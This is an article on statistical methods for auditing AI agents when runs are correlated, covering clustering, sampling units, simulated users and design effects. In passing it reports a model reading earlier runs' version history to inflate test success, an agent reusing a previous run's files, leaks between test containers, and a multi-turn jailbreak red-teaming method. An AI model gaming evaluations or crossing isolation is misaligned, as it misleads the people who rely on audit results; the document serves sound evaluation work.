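# Auditing interactive AI agents when samples are not independent or exchangeable

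## What standard guarantees assume and what an agent audit collects

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. To measure how often an agent fails, an auditor runs it on a set of tasks or collects records of its real use, then labels each run a success or a failure. The auditor reports the failure rate with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval. The formulas for this uncertainty come from general statistics. They suit a clinical trial well because one patient's recovery is ordinarily unrelated to the next patient's.

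Data from agent audits fit these formulas less well. An agent's actions depend on its earlier ones, many runs share a task or a server, users and tools change from month to month, and auditors look for new failures close to the ones they have already found. A formula for independent data will still return an interval in all these cases, but a nominal 95% interval may contain the true failure rate much less than 95% of the time, or may estimate the rate for a different mix of tasks.

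### The agent loop and the data it produces

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow roughly the same cycle. The user's request goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes back, the next prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls, or a condensed version of them if the conversation has grown too long. Earlier tool calls can also affect the model's later input by changing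 files that the agent then reads.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, write this loop down formally. Let $Z_{t-1}$ be the history before step $t$, which begins with the user's request. The agent $f$ turns the history into some reasoning $R_t$ and an action $A_t$, the environment returns an observation $O_t$, and all of these join the history:

$$(R_t, A_t) = f(Z_{t-1}), \qquad Z_t = (Z_{t-1}, R_t, A_t, O_t).$$

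A step is an action together with its observation. An episode is a complete run from a fresh start to its end, so a whole conversation counts as one episode however many turns it has. A trajectory is the full record of an episode. Because $f$ takes the entire history as input, a wrong file path at step 3 is still part of the input at every later step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude that errors at different steps of a trajectory are correlated, and that the usual assumption of independent data does not generally hold for agents that interact with an environment over many steps.

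Episodes also fall into larger groups. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent benchmark as a hierarchy: a scenario such as retail, with its tools and starting state, contains many tasks, and the agent attempts each task several times. In real use, episodes are also grouped by user, since some users open many conversations. An audit file can therefore contain much less independent information than its number of episodes suggests. One test set assembled for *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) holds 520 trajectories of agents working in a computer terminal, but these come from only 13 tasks. Statisticians use the term "cluster" for a group of observations that share a cause, such as the 40 or so attempts at one of those tasks.

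### Independent samples and exchangeable samples

Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and each gives no information about the others, as with repeated throws of one die. The nearest equivalent in an audit is to draw a task at random from a very large pool for each episode and run an unchanged agent on it in a fresh environment. The episodes are identically distributed even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because before the draw every episode has the same chance of failure, which is the average over the pool.

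Exchangeability is a weaker condition that requires only that the samples' joint distribution be the same in every order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeable samples are identically distributed but need not be independent, and they give random draws without replacement from a finite set as a standard case. For example, suppose an auditor randomly draws two different tasks from a bank of ten, of which the agent always fails two and always solves eight. A failure followed by a success has probability 2/10 × 8/9 = 16/90, and a success followed by a failure has probability 8/10 × 2/9 = 16/90. The two orders are equally likely, so the results are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a failure on the first task lowers the chance of a failure on the second from 2/10 to 1/9.

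Exchangeable samples can also be strongly dependent. Suppose a coin toss each morning picks one of two server settings, and the agent fails on 2% of that day's episodes under one setting and 20% under the other. The day's results are exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally likely. But a thousand episodes from a single day provide information about only one of the two settings.

The steps inside an episode are usually not even exchangeable. An agent has to find a file before it can edit it, so shuffling the steps would often produce a trajectory that could never have happened. *Exchangeability Testing*, from the documentation of the statistical software library MAPIE, gives the informal rule that an observation's position should not reveal that it comes from a different regime. Step 2 and step 40 of a long task will seldom meet this rule. Whole episodes are more likely to be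 exchangeable. Chen and colleagues require exchangeability among complete trajectories, separately for those that needed an intervention and those that did not. This permits dependence between trajectories but excludes a systematic difference between past and future ones.

### Three standard guarantees

A method's coverage is how often its intervals or prediction sets contain the true value. If a method has 95% coverage and many auditors repeat the whole audit, about 95 in 100 of them will obtain an interval that contains the true failure rate. The 95% describes the method rather than a single interval, because any one interval either contains the true rate or does not.

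The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, is the most familiar of these methods. If each of $n$ episodes fails with probability $p$, independently of the rest, then the probability of exactly $k$ failures is

$$P(X=k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of $k$ or more failures is 2.5%. Four failures in 100 episodes give an interval from about 1.1% to 9.9%. The formula relies on independence to multiply the probabilities of $n$ separate outcomes, and on identical distribution to use the same $p$ for each. Exchangeability alone is not enough for the interval to be valid. With the server setting above, an auditor who tests on one day gets an interval near 2% or near 20%, while the agent's long-run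 failure rate is 11%.

A special case matters a great deal for safety audits, where the auditor often sees no failure at all. The probability of a clean record over $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 episodes without a failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The exponent $n$ carries the independence assumption. Suppose instead that the 300 episodes are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and that the attempts at a task always succeed or fail together. The agent then had only 30 separate chances to fail, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^{30}$, and the bound rises to about 10%.

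Split conformal calibration sets a threshold instead of estimating a rate. Imagine a monitor that gives every episode a suspicion score, and an auditor who wants a threshold that harmless episodes will exceed at most 5% of the time. The auditor collects the scores of 99 past harmless episodes, the calibration set, and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. Then a new harmless episode arrives. If it is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, and it lands among the lowest 95 with probability 95/100. In general, with $n$ calibration scores and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score of rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and

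$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) \;\ge\; \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

This argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on whether the monitor is any good. A bad monitor keeps its false-alarm rate but misses most of the harmful episodes. The auditor does have to fix the scoring rule without looking at the calibration scores, and needs at least 19 of them for a 5% level, because with fewer no finite threshold is high enough. Exchangeability alone justifies the phrase "equally likely", even on the days with the odd server setting, provided the calibration episodes and the new one come from the same day.

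*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that the guaranteed probability is an average over both the calibration set and the new case, and does not hold conditionally on either. Even if the average false-alarm rate is 5%, one unlucky calibration set can yield a threshold that 8% of harmless episodes exceed. The rate can also be low for short episodes and high for long ones.

### How agent audits depart from these assumptions

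Dependence among observations is the most common departure from the standard assumptions. Five attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, because most of the difficulty lies in the task. Gan and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters, and found values from 0.25 to 0.81 on six of their seven collections of agent trajectories. (The seventh had only 21 trajectories.) They also tested a method that uses the exact binomial bound to decide how many trajectories an automatic judge may label without human help. The judge's error rate should exceed a chosen limit at most 5% of the time, but on a web collection with a correlation of 0.80, it exceeded the limit in 17.5% of many random redraws of the tasks. The method passed the same check on mildly clustered collections and held up in three simulated worst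 cases, because it is somewhat conservative. Clustering is therefore most dangerous when there are few tasks and many attempts at each.

The test set-up can itself create dependence between runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail for the same reason, unrelated to the agent's ability.

Distribution shift is a difference between the calibration data and the data the agent meets in use. It may come from outside, as when an airline rewrites its refund rules in March and a threshold set on February's conversations is applied to a different kind of conversation. It may also come from feedback, through the agent's own actions or the audit rule. A coding agent that merges a careless change on Monday starts Tuesday's tasks from code it wrote itself. A company that stops every episode its monitor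 flags never learns how those episodes would have ended, so its next calibration set lacks them. In each case, the new episode is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Statistical tests can look for such shifts in the order of the data, but MAPIE cautions that a test that finds no shift does not prove exchangeability, and that shuffling the data beforehand destroys evidence of a shift.

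The remaining departure comes from the auditor, who may choose tests or a stopping time based on earlier results. An auditor who sees an agent mishandle a refund will sensibly write twenty more refund tasks, but the failure rate over the enlarged set then partly reflects that choice. Reporting only clean results also distorts the findings. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% completes 100 independent tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. If the auditor runs ten such sets, the chance that at least one is clean is about 39%. If the auditor then reports only a clean set, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%, which is just below the true rate.

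Checking results repeatedly during an audit can make an ordinary 95% interval much less reliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes each and recomputed the interval after every episode. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. An auditor who stops as soon as the interval seems decisive may well stop when it misses the true value. Methods such as e-processes, which are running measures of evidence, allow auditors to check at any time.

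### A wrong error bar or a wrong estimate

These departures do different kinds of damage. Dependence by itself can leave the estimate alone. If every episode has the same failure probability $p$, the observed failure rate $\bar X$ equals $p$ on average whether or not the episodes are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Its variance is another matter:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\Big).$$

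The formula for independent data omits the covariances, which measure how much two episodes tend to fail together. When they are positive, as among attempts at one task, the true variance is larger than the formula's and the interval is too narrow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise notes that correlated errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is while the estimate remains usable. Corrections for clustering keep the estimate and widen the interval. The covariances can also be negative, as in the bank of ten tasks, and then the usual interval is wider than necessary.

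Shift can bias the estimate itself. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks, on which an agent succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. If three quarters of the requests are for the harder task, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the auditor's test set reverses these proportions, the same agent scores 65%, and a hundred times as many runs would only narrow the interval around 65%. They treat independent sampling of tasks from a common population as a modelling assumption, which the construction of a benchmark does not guarantee, and warn that extra attempts cannot make up for an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

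A single fault can also cause both problems. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. This history links the runs to one another and raises the success rate above what the agent would achieve from a fresh start, so a wider interval would not have corrected the result.

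## Choosing the sampling unit and the population it represents

An auditor first decides what to count. A customer-service agent's records consist of turns grouped into episodes, and each episode belongs to a user. Episodes can also be grouped by task family, such as refunds or seat changes, and by deployment site if several companies use the same agent. The choice of unit determines the sample size $n$ in the formulas for independent data and what the failure rate measures.

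### The unit is what the auditor drew at random

Those formulas require $n$ separate random draws from the target population, which is the collection of episodes, users or tasks that the audit's claim covers. Suppose an auditor draws 100 conversations at random from a log and labels all five turns of each. The auditor made 100 random draws, so $n$ is 100, even though the file contains 500 labels. The auditor may still report a failure rate per turn, but has to compute that rate's uncertainty from the differences between conversations.

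How large the sampling unit must be depends on the claim. Suppose a vendor tests an agent at three hospitals and records 10,000 episodes. The episodes are the sample for a claim about those three hospitals, but the sample size for a claim about hospitals in general is three, and even that assumes the vendor picked the hospitals at random instead of taking its first three customers. The same applies to task families. The test set of Gan and colleagues contains 520 terminal trajectories from 13 tasks, so it provides a lot of evidence about those tasks but little about any other task.

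The developers of most benchmarks write the tasks themselves rather than sampling them from a larger population. Only the agent's attempts are random, so an auditor can give a valid confidence interval for the failure rate on those tasks but not on others.

### Failure rates per turn, per episode and per user

Imagine that an airline's AI agent serves 100 customers in a week. Eighty of them open one conversation each. The other 20 book trips for their colleagues and open six conversations each. The resulting 200 conversations have five turns each, or 1,000 turns in total. The agent makes a serious error in 40 conversations, in only one turn of each. Four of these conversations belong to one-time customers, and the other 36 belong to 12 of the frequent customers, with three each.

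| What the auditor draws | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| One episode | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| One user, then one of that user's episodes | 0.8 × 4/80 + 0.2 × 36/120 | 10% |
| One user, with all of the week's episodes | (4 + 12) / 100 | 16% |

All four rates are correct. An airline that wants to know how many conversations its staff will have to repair needs the rate per conversation, 20%. A regulator who asks how many customers met an error needs the rate per customer, 16%. The rate per customer depends on the period covered, since a larger share of customers would meet at least one error over a month. The rate per turn depends on the agent's style. If the agent asked more confirming questions and each conversation grew to ten turns, the same 40 errors would give a rate of 2% per turn.

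An auditor can sometimes sample one unit and report a rate for another. A random sample of episodes will include, on average, six times as many from each frequent customer as from each one-time customer. If the auditor gives each frequent customer's episodes a weight of 1/6, the error rate becomes (4 + 36/6) / (80 + 120/6) = 10%, the third row of the table. This method cannot produce the 16% figure, because the auditor cannot tell from single episodes whether the 36 errors fell on 12 customers or on 20.

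Published estimates differ depending on whether the unit is the user or the message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure signs in users rather than model failures, but a failure rate would change with its unit in the same way. The estimates for suicidal thinking, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as unit, because the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

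### Making episodes independent by design

The turns of a conversation necessarily depend on one another, but an auditor can prevent one episode from affecting the next. Before each episode, the testing software creates a new user account, loads a clean copy of the database, restores the agent's files and tools from a stored image, and clears the agent's memory and any caches. Every episode then starts from the same state. The auditor also fixes the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools, and of any model that plays the user. Otherwise, a provider's update during the audit would make early and late episodes come from different distributions.

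Attempts at the same task remain dependent even with a clean reset between them. If the claim concerns a pool of tasks, the auditor needs to either draw a new random task for each episode or treat the task as the sampling unit.

A badly timed reset can ruin the results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in the use of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. To score an episode, τ-bench records the agent's result, resets the database, and carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state. It then leaves the database in that state. Chen's separate scoring program read the database afterwards, so it often scored the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The measured success rate over 4,320 episodes was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against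 a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent came first. Running a dummy agent that does nothing is an easy way to check for this kind of fault, since it should fail every task that requires a change to the database.

Even episodes that are otherwise separate share the machines they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. An auditor who runs every episode on one set-up measures the failure rate only for that set-up. To make a claim about several set-ups, the auditor has to assign episodes to them at random.

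Clearing an agent's memory between episodes is the wrong choice if the released product will keep it. A travel assistant that remembers a passenger's wrong passport number may fail on every later booking, and an audit that clears the memory before each booking would not detect this. When memory is kept, the independent unit is a whole series of episodes in one account, started from an empty memory. *When Does Memory Help?*, a 2026 evaluation of agents with long-term memory, uses series of four to six linked episodes that share the same entities.

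### Links between episodes that look separate

Those linked episodes shared a database as well as a memory, which caused false successes. In early runs of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), some agents issued refunds in an episode where the user had told them to wait. A later episode that tested whether the agent remembered the refund then counted as a success because the money had already gone out. The revised rule counts a success only if the required change happened during that episode. In 22 of 9,940 episodes, the change was already in place at the start, and these now count as failures. The new rule corrects the labels but leaves the episodes linked, so the series remains the sampling unit for any interval estimate.

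Files can connect runs in the same way. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent that looked for a folder of simulated data from a previous run and used it to skip computation that other agents had to do. The paper recommends a separate workspace for each run.

Separate containers, which are isolated software environments on one machine, may still share a network. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. With the default settings of one coding agent, they could pass data between containers over a shared network. Another set-up gave each run its own network and blocked the direct request. Several browser benchmarks used shared accounts and application servers, so one run could affect another that started hours later. τ-bench's retail tasks loaded fresh data for every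 trial. Wu and colleagues tested whether information could pass between runs, not whether agents pass it in practice. Their results still mean that an auditor has to inspect the actual installation, because the same benchmark may be isolated in one laboratory and connected in another.

Caches and rate limits are harder to notice because no agent has to do anything unusual. A cache stores the answer to a search and reuses it, so one wrong answer can reach twenty episodes. With a rate limit, a provider refuses requests above a quota. If 50 episodes run at once and exceed it, many of them may fail in the same minute. An auditor can look for both problems by recording each episode's start time and server and checking whether failures cluster. Running the episodes in random order also helps, because it spreads a period of failures across agents and kinds of task.

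### C3LLM: intervals for whole conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) chose the conversation as their sampling unit. Their method, C3LLM, estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful response at some point in a five-query conversation. They built 68 test scenarios from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 28 on chemical and biological harms and 40 on cybercrime. Each scenario has one harmful goal and a set of 100 related queries.

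The queries of a scenario form a graph. Two queries are neighbours if a numerical measure of their similarity in meaning lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so that they are related without being near copies. A conversation is a random sequence of queries $\gamma = (v_0, \dots, v_4)$ from this graph. It follows a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The state consists of the current query $v_t$ and the set $S_t$ of queries already used, which prevents repeats. For a sequence built from its first query onwards,

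$$\Pr(\gamma) \;\propto\; \mu(v_0) \prod_{t=1}^{4} \Pr(v_t, S_t \mid v_{t-1}, S_{t-1}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the first query. The right-hand side needs rescaling because some sequences run out of unused neighbours before the fifth query. Wang and colleagues tested four distributions:

- Random node: every query comes from the whole set with equal probability, and with probability 0.2 it carries a "jailbreak", an added text meant to get past the model's refusals.
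- Graph path: the last query comes from the whole set, and the process walks backwards from it through unused neighbours.
- Graph path to target: the same, except that the last query comes from those most similar to the harmful goal.
- Adaptive: after the model answers, neighbours at least as close to the goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others, and after a refusal the weights are reversed.

A judge, here the language model GPT-4o, checks each response $r_i$ and returns $J(r_i) = 1$ if it is harmful with respect to the goal. The quantity of interest is

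$$p = \Pr_{\gamma \sim D}\big[\, J(r_i) = 1 \text{ for at least one } i \,\big]$$

for a chosen distribution $D$. For each model, scenario and distribution, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations and computed the exact binomial 95% interval. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the median lower and upper ends over the scenarios in each category, in per cent.

| Category and model | Random node | Graph path | Graph path to target | Adaptive |
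|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chemical and biological* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–45.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
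| *Cybercrime* | | | | |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

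The binomial interval is valid here even though the fifth response depends on the four before it. Let $X_j$ equal 1 if conversation $j$ contains a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Dependence between turns within a conversation affects only $p$, the probability that $X_j = 1$. Each conversation starts with an empty history and a new random draw, so $X_1, \dots, X_{50}$ are independent and share the same $p$, and their sum has a binomial distribution. This also holds for the adaptive distribution, because the adaptation starts over in each conversation. The interval would not be valid if a tester reused a successful wording from conversation 12 in conversation 13, or counted the 250 responses as the sample.

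The table's entries are medians, and a median of interval endpoints has no 95% guarantee. That guarantee applies to each of the 1,632 intervals (68 scenarios, four distributions, six models), about 80 of which could miss their true values. Fifty conversations are also a small sample for assessing a safe model. If none of the 50 contains a harmful response, the interval is 0.0 to 7.1%, so the model could still respond harmfully in one conversation out of 15.

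Wang and colleagues also compared their lower bounds with simpler tests. For DeepSeek-R1 in cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded the rate of harmful responses to single queries by more than 5 percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of scenario and distribution. Much of this gap may come from changing the unit from a single query to a conversation. If each query independently had a 10% chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one in five queries would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Fixed conversations of five queries are a fairer comparison, and the lower bound exceeded their harmful rate by more than 5 points in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

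Each interval holds only for the distribution that produced it. In the chemical and biological category, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 drops from 55–82% to 22–50% when graph paths replace the random jailbreak queries, although the model and the underlying queries stay the same. Language models wrote the queries, and Wang and colleagues set the probabilities with which the process chooses among them. Nobody knows how often real users would produce such a conversation, so the interval does not estimate the rate of harm in use.

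### How far test conversations resemble real ones

Researchers raised this problem for ordinary benchmarks before agents were common. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou et al., 2024) points out that a plain average gives every test item the same weight, as if the items were a random sample from real use. Siska and colleagues replaced the equal weights with 100,000 random sets of weights on four benchmarks of language understanding and summarisation. On three of them, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings, while on the summarisation benchmark the order almost never changed. In separate tests that weighted items by how similarly the models performed on them, some models moved by five ranks. Because random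 weights do not describe any actual group of users, the random-weight results show how much a ranking can depend on the weights, but not which ranking is right for a given use.

Agent benchmarks also differ from real use in that a language model often plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the role instructions.

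Differences in the conversations may explain why simulated customers are easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake. In one conversation about returning an air purifier, the person needed eight turns and the simulator three. Instructing one simulator to behave more like a person made it less polite but too uncertain, and its overall similarity to people fell. The human figure also has limits, because the participants were paid to play a customer, all of them lived in the United States, and an automatic check removed conversations in which they played the role badly.

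Similar averages can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent had succeeded with a simulated user in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of five runs. The average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulator, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. But the typical gap at a given level was 15 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. Part of the first gap probably comes from how the tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row, so the agent could probably already complete some of the tasks in the lowest group occasionally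 with the simulator. Selection is less likely to explain the second gap, since the agent's average over all retail tasks with the same simulator was about 68%.

Success rates also depend on which model simulates the user. With the agent fixed, Seshadri and colleagues obtained rates from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of retail tasks by changing only the model that played the customer. Rates also differed between groups of real users. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between young participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant. An audit that reports one rate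 for "users" therefore has to state which groups of users it sampled and in what proportions.

Replaying real conversations avoids the need to invent customers, but the recorded customers were replying to a different agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking of agents holds. An audit that reports a failure rate for real customers should calculate the interval from the human conversations and recruit participants, as far as possible, from the people who will use the agent.

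## Error bars when turns, runs and tasks are correlated

An auditor who draws conversations at random but scores every turn needs a wider confidence interval than if the turns were independent, because turns in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. The same applies to repeated runs of one task, tasks from one code repository and conversations with one user. The increase in width depends on the size of these clusters and their intraclass correlation.

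### The design effect

Suppose an audit covers $k$ conversations of $m$ turns each, or $n = km$ turns in total. Every turn's result has variance $\sigma^2$. Two turns of the same conversation have covariance $r\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the intraclass correlation, and turns of different conversations are uncorrelated. The variance of the observed failure rate is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances, and each turn has $m-1$ others in its conversation, which makes $n(m-1)$ covariances:

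$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big].$$

The first factor, $\sigma^2/n$, is the variance for $n$ independent turns. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 2,000 turns in conversations of 20 with $r = 0.3$, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 turns count as about 299 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 2.6 (√6.7) times as wide as one that assumes independence.

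Longer conversations add very little information. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $k/r$, so 100 conversations with $r = 0.3$ never count as more than 333 independent turns. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for a single cluster, which can never provide more information than $1/r$ independent observations.

A tiny correlation can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of neighbouring rank on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose 14 subjects contain about 859 questions each. The median intraclass correlation of the difference between two models was only 0.001, but this gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair, whose gap came mainly from a few subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

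When clusters differ in size, the average size is often used for $m$, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* calls this a reasonable approximation. It can go badly wrong if a few conversations are very long. The derivation above then gives

$$1 + \Big(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{n} - 1\Big)\,r,$$

where $m_c$ is the number of turns in conversation $c$. Suppose 90 conversations have 10 turns and 10 conversations have 110. There are again 2,000 turns and an average of 20 per conversation, but the design effect is 1 + 64 × 0.3 = 20.2, and the turns count as only 99.

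### A clean record over 3,000 turns

Suppose an agent makes no serious error in 60 conversations of 50 turns each, or 3,000 turns in total. If the turns are independent, the earlier formula for a clean record gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If all the turns in a conversation pass or fail together, there are only 60 independent samples, and the bound is 4.9%.

We cannot tell from the data which bound is closer to the truth, because every turn has the same result and estimating $r$ requires variation. The 4.9% bound has the advantage of needing no assumption about the turns within a conversation. It is an upper limit on the share of conversations with at least one failure, and if all conversations are the same length, the failure rate per turn cannot be higher than that share.

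An auditor who wants a tighter bound has to take $r$ from other data and assume how failures are spread across conversations. If 30% of turns fail in a few conversations and none fail in the rest, $r$ is about 0.3 and the bound on the failure rate per turn is 1.5%. If each conversation has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with $r = 0.3$, the bound is about 0.6%. The design effect describes the variance of an average, which is not enough to determine the probability of a record with no failures.

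Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to single prompts. AdvBench has 520 adversarial prompts, more than the 299 independent trials needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But if those prompts were 260 requests, each worded two ways, and both wordings always had the same outcome, they would provide only 260 independent trials, which is too few.

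### Clustered standard errors

Once there are some failures, an auditor can estimate the uncertainty directly, without calculating $r$. The standard error of a failure rate is the standard deviation it would show over repeated audits, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the clustered standard error from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score of turn $i$ in conversation $c$, and $\bar s$ the average over all $n$ turns. Then

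$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

For each conversation, the inner sum adds up the turns' deviations from the overall average. These mostly cancel when the turns are unrelated, but when turns fail together, their deviations have the same sign and add up to a large sum, which raises the standard error. The formula allows clusters to differ in size and in how strongly they are correlated internally, but it assumes that the clusters are independent of one another and that there are enough of them.

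The airline example from the previous section, with errors in 40 of 200 conversations, shows the calculation with users as clusters. At that 20% rate, the expected number of conversations with errors is 0.2 for a user with one conversation and 1.2 for a user with six.

| Customers | Number | Errors minus expected errors, per customer | Contribution to the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time, no error | 76 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 3.04 |
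| One-time, error | 4 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 2.56 |
| Frequent, no error | 8 | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 | 11.52 |
| Frequent, three errors | 12 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | 38.88 |

The contributions add up to 56, so the clustered standard error is √56 / 200, or 3.7 percentage points. The formula for independent conversations gives 2.8 points. If the 100 customers are a random sample of the airline's customers, the 95% interval is 12.7% to 27.3% rather than 14.5% to 25.5%.

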